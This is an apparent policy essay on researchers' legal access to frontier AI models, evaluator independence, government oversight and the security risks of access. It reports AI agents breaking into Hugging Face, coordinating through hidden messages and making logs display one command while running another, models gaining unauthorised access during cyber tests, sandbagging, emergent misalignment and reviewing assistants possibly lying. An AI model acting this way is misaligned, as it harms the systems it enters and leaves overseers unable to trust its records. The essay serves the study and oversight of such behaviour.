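The usual reply to all of these concerns is to give evaluators publication rights. It is hard to completely silence an evaluator that can report what it asked for, what the company refused and what it had to remove. METR used such rights in its November assessment, and readers could see that they were missing most of the best evidence. But they still had to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, so publication rights do more to reveal the limits of an evaluation than to let others check it.

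The July bill would go further in some respects. It would permit redactions only where reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or a few other interests, and would require the public version to justify them. The government could read the full report and review a disputed redaction within 30 days. But only federal officials and participating state attorneys general could request a review, so an academic who suspected that a company had hidden something would have to persuade one of them to request one.

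Another difficulty is that licensing works best when a profession agrees on how to do its job. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an applicant's methods were adequate before experts had agreed on what counts as adequate. The bill requires the government to revoke a licence if new technology makes an IVO's methods obsolete, but a small group of evaluators working mostly in private could all miss the same problems for years before anyone noticed.

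More open research could help find those blind spots, and some professional evaluators want it too. Transluce says embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight and that it will continue to support efforts to expand access for other researchers.

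## What outside researchers have found and how much access they needed

The case for a right of access depends largely on whether outside researchers find problems that developers and authorities miss. They sometimes do, but several important findings required only an ordinary account or a service that developers already sell. Most of the recent findings that required deep access came from METR, which worked by agreement with the developers. In some of those cases, the developer already knew what METR reported to the public.

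### Findings made with an ordinary account

In 2023 AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics tested Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot later renamed Copilot, with questions that voters might ask before elections in Switzerland and two German states. In *Generative AI and Elections* (2023), they reported factual errors in about a third of the answers, including wrong election dates and invented scandals about candidates. Microsoft said it would address the problems, but a new sample a month later showed little improvement.

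The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT for *Fake Friend* (2025) by posing as 13-year-olds and asking about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It also collected 1,200 responses to 60 prompts on these subjects and judged 53% of the responses harmful. OpenAI replied that it was still improving how the chatbot handled sensitive conversations, so it presumably knew about the problem in general terms. The group chose its prompts because they were risky, so the figure does not show how often real teenagers get harmful answers.

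A statutory access right would have made little difference to either finding, because both groups could already ask the questions they wanted. A safe harbor would have been more useful, since posing as a child or seeking harmful answers can break a developer's terms. The groups also lacked records of real conversations, which could have shown how many people received bad answers.

### A discovery that needed fine-tuning

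In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells to customers to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user was not warned about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Prompts alone would not have revealed this effect. It disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user had asked for insecure code for a class.

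OpenAI does not seem to have known about this beforehand. Its researchers later examined the model's internals and found a pattern of activity associated with "toxic" characters that helped explain the behaviour. The original team could not examine GPT-4o's internals.

The researchers therefore did not need a legal right to make the discovery, but they depended on a commercial service that OpenAI could have withdrawn or restricted. A right to fine-tune would have protected the project, and a right to white-box access would have let outsiders investigate the cause.

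### What tests through an interface cannot settle

Professional evaluators sometimes have little more access than customers do, although they often start before a model's release. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an interface on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR did not have enough hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged, partly from a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

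METR's work served more as a check on the developer than as a discovery, and better tests might have helped METR more than deeper access. A legal right covering only released models would not have let an academic team do the same work in time to influence the release.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance. Uuk quotes this warning and argues that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning. A right to read reasoning traces would have helped, even though traces do not always reflect the model's actual reasoning.

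### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, describes how agents with impossible tasks started leaving one another messages in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

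METR needed the raw reasoning traces to work out why the agents acted as they did. The traces indicated that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. The transcripts also showed that agents had found a way to make the record display one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, although all of these cases were small trials.

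METR's access grew during the investigation. OpenAI first invited the team for two days and gave it about 285 selected transcripts. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back and gave it a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The agents in this larger sample had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR significantly expanded and revised its report as a result.

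It is unclear how much of this OpenAI already knew. Fortune (2026) reports that the company was unaware of the attack as it happened. But OpenAI had started its own investigation before METR arrived, and disclosed the message board at a conference three weeks before METR published. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed its analysis. The public did learn a lot. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed only one or two agents were responsible.

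A statutory right could have allowed researchers to ask more questions. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A public body would have needed time to vet academics, so they would probably have been too late to join a live investigation, but they could have studied the records afterwards. They still could not have queried the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. A statute would need to require developers to preserve models involved in serious incidents. It would also need to provide a budget, since METR used roughly $400,000 of free credits in six days.

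METR admits in a footnote that it knew its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Still, its admission is the best argument for a legal right of access in this case, because researchers who could demand the records would not have to worry about being invited back.

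The investigation would also benefit from replication. Three people could not read so many long transcripts in six days, so METR relied heavily on AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The assistants overlooked data, invented differences between datasets, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were reviewing. METR could not rule out that the assistants had lied. Another team could repeat the analysis with a different model, but only if it could get the transcripts from OpenAI.

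### What METR learned from Anthropic's private reports

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. As early as 2025, it shared unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Comparing these drafts with the public versions gives an idea of what outsiders miss.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the overall risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of their safeguards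 or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic already knew about these examples, but the review warned readers that the public version could give them too much confidence.

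This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The important evidence was in the company's documents, so a right to test models would not have helped an academic reach the same conclusion, though a right to read unredacted risk reports might have.

METR had much more access when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, including computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised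 by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement behind this estimate, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent progress look faster than it was.

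Here too, Anthropic's private report was less reassuring than the public one. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the real figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but said the July models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

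None of the main proposals for a researchers' right of access clearly covers months of interviews or data on a company's headcount. An embedded evaluator or a public authority is better placed to do research that needs them.

Outside reviews can also pressure a developer to improve its argument. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic claimed that the risk from automated research was very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

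### An incident that Anthropic had missed

The clearest example of a developer missing something comes from Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during the tests. It had found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator that had not yet seen the evidence, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed. This set contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

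Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

METR did not spot the fourth incident itself, and Anthropic might have found it eventually, but having to hand over evidence gave the company a reason to check that it was complete. A request from a regulator, a licensed auditor or a vetted academic could have had the same effect if it covered the transcripts as well as the model. Public bodies also make their own discoveries. The UK AI Security Institute saw Claude Mythos 5 take unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

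METR's work is strong evidence for outside scrutiny but weaker evidence for a right of access reserved for academics and civil society, because METR has specialist staff and got its access through its relationships with developers. Developers have rarely given a university team the same access, so nobody knows whether one would have done as well.

### How much access evaluators get and need

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined what kinds of access different research projects need. They proposed controlled interfaces that would let researchers do more than send prompts while the developer kept the weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) went further in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, arguing that auditors should be able to inspect and fine-tune models and see information about how the developer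 built and tested them. One reason they gave was that black-box methods are unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

Their basic argument has held up well, but the evidence available to outsiders has changed. Some evaluators can now read models' reasoning traces, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators also increasingly study what agents do inside a company. METR (2026) considers regularly assessing a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its public release. White-box access to a model would not have shown METR the messages that 1,200 agents sent each other.

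Most evaluators have had far less access than this. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that developers usually limited evaluators to black-box access, gave them little information and often allowed them days instead of weeks. Evaluators could not verify some of the information they received. OpenAI, for example, gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

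The paper proposes three levels of access and matches them to terms in the EU's code of practice. The code promises evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable | Term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with reasoning traces | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
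| 2 | Fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internals | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities | "The state of the art" |
| 3 | Full access to activations and more flexible fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" |

The second level includes log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Evaluators can use these, instead of collecting thousands of samples, to estimate how often a model would give a rare but dangerous answer. Deeper access can also correct exaggerated fears, because evaluators have more context and can rerun tests that seem to show a dangerous ability.

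Charnock and colleagues based these levels on published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts. They did not measure how many dangerous abilities evaluators miss at each level, so a legislature cannot use the paper to determine exactly how much access to require. But the paper shows that a statute would have to be more specific than the code's "appropriate".

### Could researchers use open-weight models instead?

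Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so academics can inspect it, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards without asking permission. They can also keep a copy indefinitely, which makes it much easier for another team to repeat their work. If academics can learn most of what they need from open-weight models, the case for a legal right of access to closed models is much weaker.

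This objection holds for much basic research. Charnock and colleagues drew on studies of open-weight models to identify what white-box methods can reveal, such as dangerous abilities that prompting alone misses. The team that discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model. Researchers could therefore have discovered it without access to any closed model, and they could study its causes in far more detail on Qwen.

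However, Qwen gave misaligned answers much less often than GPT-4o. Someone who tested only Qwen would have known that the effect was possible but would have underestimated its strength in GPT-4o, which far more people used. The size of an effect can depend on a model's training, abilities and exact version, so researchers can't say how serious a problem is in a closed model without testing that model.

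Open-weight models are even less useful for studying a company's conduct. Research on them could not have shown that Bing Chat was giving voters the wrong election dates, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared or that OpenAI's agents were sending each other messages. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Regulators and the public need facts like these to judge a particular company, although the examples make open-weight research look less useful than it is because they all concern closed models and their developers.

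The two kinds of research can support each other. The university team could develop its test for sandbagging on an open-weight model, measure how often the test wrongly flags a model that isn't sandbagging, and publish the method for others to criticise. It could then ask for a limited period of fine-tuning on the closed model instead of open-ended access. A public body would find such a request easier to assess, and the developer would have less reason to object that the team was searching without a specific question.

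## Whether public bodies have the capacity and independence to do this alone

If only authorities can compel access, they need enough staff to use the power well and enough independence to report what they find. Even a modest request for fine-tuning needs someone with technical knowledge to assess it, and the public bodies that employ such people are small. The AI Office can already compel access, but the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, can test models only if developers cooperate.

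### Staff, money and workload

The AI Office had roughly 165 staff in August 2026, according to Forkast, but most of them work outside its safety unit. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had just over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the figure at 36 in late July.

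Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times article from late September that still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit. The 38 may have joined other units, may not have started yet, or may be the existing team rather than new recruits.

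The UK's AI Security Institute is better funded. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, so its total headcount is probably higher. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies.

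ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, calls CAISI "tiny" and puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and considers it inadequate. In six days on the Hugging Face investigation, METR used free credits worth roughly $400,000, which is 4% of a $10 million budget.

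CAISI also lacks a permanent leader. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the government hired and fired one director within days in April, and that the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

People disagree about what counts as a major release, so it is hard to say how many models these bodies would need to test. Between 9 June and 17 July 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5, China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, and China's Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. At that pace, there would be nearly 40 major releases a year, although such a short period may not be typical.

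If an authority assigned five people to each of 40 models for 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's code of practice sets for most evaluations, it would need about 18 full-time staff, or nearly half of the AI Office's safety unit. The Office could skip minor updates, but it also has to deal with incidents and check developers' paperwork. Forkast reports that the Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 developers. Deeper investigations take much longer. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took eleven weeks.

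### What government evaluators have achieved

The UK institute shows that a public body can do excellent technical work. The New York Times reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its red team recently took about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT. In April it was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

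The institute has also tested whether models from Anthropic and OpenAI can attack a corporate network. The New York Times reports that the 32-step attack would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, but that the models could complete it much faster. The institute also studies whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour, which is close to the university team's question about sandbagging.

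When the institute finds a problem, it tells the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. This is a useful outside check. A university team would probably have struggled to get access to a model like Mythos, which Anthropic was keeping from the public.

The institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot order a developer to fix anything. The New York Times reports that developers do not tell the institute's researchers how they train their top models. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Some of this secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outside scientists from checking the work.

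CAISI has evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and reported significant security weaknesses. The AI Office has not announced any evaluations yet, so its technical ability is hard to judge.

### The argument from capacity

A legal power to test models achieves little if the authority lacks the staff to use it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, makes this point about a proposal that OpenAI published in June. The proposal would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A developer would therefore lose little by waiting for an overworked CAISI to miss it. Khan, who works at the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

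Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or reverse releases that fail its tests. Without a deadline, a short-staffed agency with this power would hold up safe models as well as dangerous ones, and would probably come under pressure to test less thoroughly.

One response is to give the agency more staff. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that AI may need serious regulation within ten years, and possibly within two. Bullock thinks only the federal government has the resources and constitutional authority to do this, and that Congress should start now because the government cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months. The draft Great American AI Act, which Bullock would support with changes, would give CAISI $100 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the bill, has said CAISI probably needs close to that amount, according to FedScoop's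 *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Bullock's argument is a good reason to fund public evaluators, but not to give access only to them. Hiring takes time even when the money is available. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes an office that attracted some excellent researchers but had trouble recruiting enough staff for well over 100 responsibilities.

Vetted academics could add to the workforce sooner, and universities or research funders would pay their salaries. They would also cover subjects that public evaluators tend to leave aside. The UK institute concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people. The AI Office's technical staff are particularly strong in cybersecurity. Neither body seems to have much spare capacity to study questions such as whether a chatbot gives voters the wrong election date.

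Khan, by contrast, argues that because the US has only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That may be true for pre-release tests, which must follow a strict timetable. The argument is less convincing for open-ended research, where several teams can work on different questions without a launch deadline.

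### What outside researchers would cost the authority

Extra researchers would create work for the public body, which would have to read their applications, check their security, hear developers' objections and investigate any leaks. If each application took ten days of staff time, 100 applications a year would occupy between four and five full-time employees. This is a lot for a safety unit of about 40 people, especially if it needs the same experts for urgent investigations.

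But the AI Office would not have to do all the vetting. A research funder could judge whether a project was worthwhile, as the National Science Foundation would under the US bill on access to social media data. The AI Office could then focus on projects that involved dangerous abilities or deep access. A project that needed only free queries could go through a much shorter procedure.

More teams would not fix every shortage, either. The UK institute warned in July that evaluators who use too little computing power may underestimate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A poorly funded academic team could publish a reassuring result only because it stopped testing too early. Supervisors should at least require teams to report how much computing power they used. A well-funded public body may well be the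 better choice for the most expensive tests.

### The US administration's control of new models

A well-staffed public evaluator could still hide its findings or favor some companies. In 2026 the US administration took much more control over new models but revealed little about how it used that control.

President Trump's 2 June executive order invites developers to let the government assess certain models for up to 30 days before the developers share them with "trusted partners", according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. A classified benchmarking process determines which models are covered. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

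On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models. Bullock thinks the decision may have been justified on security grounds, but criticises the lack of due process for the company. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wider launch.

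Anthropic and OpenAI used to decide for themselves which organisations could try their most powerful models early. In July, the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying the Trump administration had taken over this decision. One person said future launches would need explicit government approval for each partner.

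The White House finished a framework for evaluating advanced models in early August but decided to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting about it. The public could not find out which models the framework covered, what thresholds it set or who the trusted partners were. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

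### Could authorities withhold findings or favour firms?

The pause on CAISI's reports is the best evidence that a government may withhold findings. The pause was not complete, because CAISI's page on the website of its parent agency, NIST, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2 published a week after the reported pause. But GLM-5.2 is Chinese, like the DeepSeek models that CAISI had already evaluated publicly. Three evaluations are too few to establish a pattern, but if CAISI kept publishing assessments of Chinese models while its other reports stayed paused, Americans would learn more from their government about the flaws of foreign models than about those of the models they mostly use.

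In November, ABC News cited two anonymous former officials as saying that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, though they have not shown that anyone has changed a finding. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and money.

The evidence of favouritism also mostly shows that it could happen. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers saw the framework before smaller ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out. Seeing the rules early gives companies time to prepare, which is an advantage even if officials apply the rules fairly. The Center for American Progress describes a more serious hypothetical abuse, in which an administration gives its own party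 early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the opposition. The think tank strongly opposes the administration, but the secrecy would make such a decision hard to detect.

The criticism also comes from outside the administration's usual opponents. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects to keeping the framework hidden, and Stan describes a coalition of left- and right-wing groups that wants the White House to publish it.

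The administration disputes that it controls releases. A White House official told CNBC that all testing and meetings with government experts are voluntary, and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official said the aim was to improve security "without stifling innovation". The June order also rules out a mandatory licence. Some secrecy is legitimate, because publishing a cyber test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. But those risks are not a reason to keep the White House from publishing general criteria for choosing partners or a procedure for appeals.

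The request is also hard to call purely voluntary, because it came two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models off the market. Even if the administration never threatened OpenAI, the company had good reason to cooperate.

### Can courts, legislatures and auditors keep an agency honest?

Supporters of public evaluators can reply that legislatures, courts and public auditors can correct an agency that abuses its power.

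In June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that open findings help other researchers and the wider industry, but agrees that the government must protect sensitive systems. The same week, a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In August members of Congress asked again why the reports had stopped. In November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing, so these efforts had achieved little after five months.

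Courts work best for people who know that an agency has harmed them. A developer can challenge an order to withdraw its model, but a researcher cannot challenge an agency for suppressing a finding that the researcher has never heard of. US freedom-of-information law does not help much with classified results, because it exempts properly classified material. Public auditors may be able to see more, but they usually check whether an agency followed its procedures and would need technical help to repeat a model evaluation.

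Parliamentary questions have at least produced useful information in the EU, where the Commission disclosed the size of its safety unit because a member of the European Parliament asked. Uuk's newsletter reports that another member, Axel Voss, has publicly criticised the enforcement of the AI Act despite being an ally of the Commission's president. The Commission also faces political pressures, including fears that tougher rules would harm Europe's economy or its relations with other countries.

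Outside researchers could make all these checks more effective. If a vetted team found a serious flaw in a model that an authority had approved, legislators could ask about that specific flaw, and a court might have evidence to consider. The team would need to be free to publish without the authority's approval. Otherwise, the government could suppress the team's findings as well as the authority's.

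A researchers' right of access would still be open to political interference, because a public body would decide who qualified. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could reject applications from that developer's critics or leave them unanswered. To make this harder, a statute could give the decision to a research funder with independent reviewers, set a deadline, require written reasons for refusals and let applicants appeal to a court. It could also require the funder to publish how many applications it had rejected for each developer's models, so that outsiders could notice if one company seemed to be protected.

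## Security and misuse risks of wider access

Even with careful vetting by a public body, some approved teams may lose, sell or misuse what developers must give them. The damage would depend on what the team had received. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, but a statute could grant fine-tuning, and even white-box access, without letting researchers download a copy. Most of the other risks are easier to contain, though some would arise under any useful access right.

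### Which kinds of access create which risks

Theft of the weights is the worst case because the thief can run the model anywhere, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot switch it off. Letting researchers study the model on the developer's servers is much safer than giving them copies, but not risk-free. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone with full access to a model's activations and gradients (the signals that guide changes to its weights in training) might be able to reconstruct some of its internal parameters, or even the weights. They think controlled interfaces and on-site work can reduce this risk.

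A rival can also copy many of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Educational accounts and security research programmes were among the most common routes for setting up such accounts, so Anthropic tightened its checks on them. The same month, OpenAI complained to US lawmakers about Chinese university research labs as well as companies, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). In September, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected similar US allegations and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's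 *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

An academic access scheme could make copying models easier if a front organisation posed as a research group, especially if it could see raw reasoning traces. Anthropic believes that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. A limit on each account's queries low enough to stop the copying would also stop some honest research. Anthropic's figures imply an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per fraudulent account, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate needed 1,200 responses for its study of ChatGPT.

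A bill in the US House of Representatives would ask NIST to write voluntary standards against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that NIST would first have to define an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models develop. A careless definition could also cover an academic who trains a small model on a large one's answers to study both.

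Versions without safeguards are more directly dangerous. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who gets a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack. A right of access could lead to such misuse, because researchers need these versions to tell whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it. But anyone can already remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the extra danger comes from whatever the closed model can do that the best open-weight models cannot. A statute could reduce this danger by giving researchers access to older models first, though this would hinder some research on the latest ones.

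Researchers also produce dangerous information, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a model's filters. That prompt could leak even from a study that used only an ordinary account, so a safe harbor carries this risk too. Deeper access increases the risk, because a team that can examine the filters directly will learn more about their weaknesses. But the flaw exists whether or not a researcher finds it, and a developer that hears about it early has a chance to repair it.

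| Risk | Access that creates it | Would an academic scheme add to it? | Can the developer limit the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A copy of the weights or, less probably, extensive white-box access | A lot if researchers get copies, otherwise a little | Hardly at all |
| Copying abilities | Large numbers of answers, especially with reasoning traces | Somewhat, though rivals already use ordinary accounts | Only by stopping further queries |
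| Harmful use of a version without safeguards | A helpful-only version, or fine-tuning without filters | Yes, if the statute includes this access | Yes, by closing the account, but not harm already done |
| Leak of unpublished flaws | Any access, including an ordinary account | Yes, and more with deeper access | Usually, by fixing the flaw |

### Why the number of teams matters

Giving out copies of a model's weights becomes riskier as more teams receive them. If each team has a 0.1% chance of a serious leak in any year, and the teams' risks are independent, the chance that no team has a leak that year is 0.999 to the power of the number of teams. The chance of at least one leak in a year is therefore about 1% with 10 teams and about 18% with 200. Over five years, the chance with 200 teams rises to about 63%.

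The 0.1% figure is invented, because nobody has enough experience with such schemes to estimate a real one. Real risks are also not independent. If all the teams used the same storage software, one flaw could expose every copy at once. Shared weaknesses can make it less likely that any team leaks in a given year, but more likely that many leak together. Teams would also differ in how careful they were, and a thief would look for the least careful.

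If the weights never leave the developer's systems, researchers have no copies to lose, and the remaining risk is that somebody extracts the weights through the research interface. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each team adds a 0.001% chance of extraction and that the interface has a 0.1% chance of a flaw that lets in an attacker. The table shows the chance that the weights leak at least once in a year.

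| Arrangement | 10 teams | 200 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Every team has a copy and a 0.1% risk | 1% | 18% |
| The same, except that one careless team has a 10% risk | 11% | 26% |
| The weights stay with the developer | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The table excludes the risk that the developer could lose the weights through its own mistakes, which exists even without an access scheme. One careless team among ten produces more than half the risk of 200 careful ones, so security rules may matter as much as a cap on the number of teams. Keeping the weights in one place reduces risk more than either measure, provided that extracting them through an interface is much harder than copying a file. It does not prevent leaks of findings or misuse of accounts, which become more likely with every team that joins.

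### Has a vetted researcher ever leaked a model?

The closest known case is the leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Meta approved researchers case by case and let them download the model's weights. Within days of the model's announcement, anyone could download the full model through the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) complained in a letter to the company.

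It is unclear whether an approved researcher leaked the weights. A Meta spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. In *Facebook’s Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan*, Al-Sibai inferred from how Meta had distributed the model that the leaker was most likely someone with early access. Either way, Meta's vetting did not keep the weights private for long.

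The senators asked Meta how it had vetted researchers and whether it had considered giving them access through an interface instead. An access law should take that approach, since people who could only query LLaMA on Meta's servers would not have had a file to share. The leak does not seem to have harmed Meta much, since the company published the weights of its next models itself. A leak of a current model that can break into company networks could be far more serious.

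Unauthorized people can also gain remote access. In April 2026 a small group in a private online chat reportedly started using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced it, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a report that the group had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating. It had limited the model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, a security executive at another firm, estimated that this gave thousands of people access and said a leak was "bound to happen". A public body should therefore count the people who can log in, because counting only approved institutions could make a scheme look much smaller than it is.

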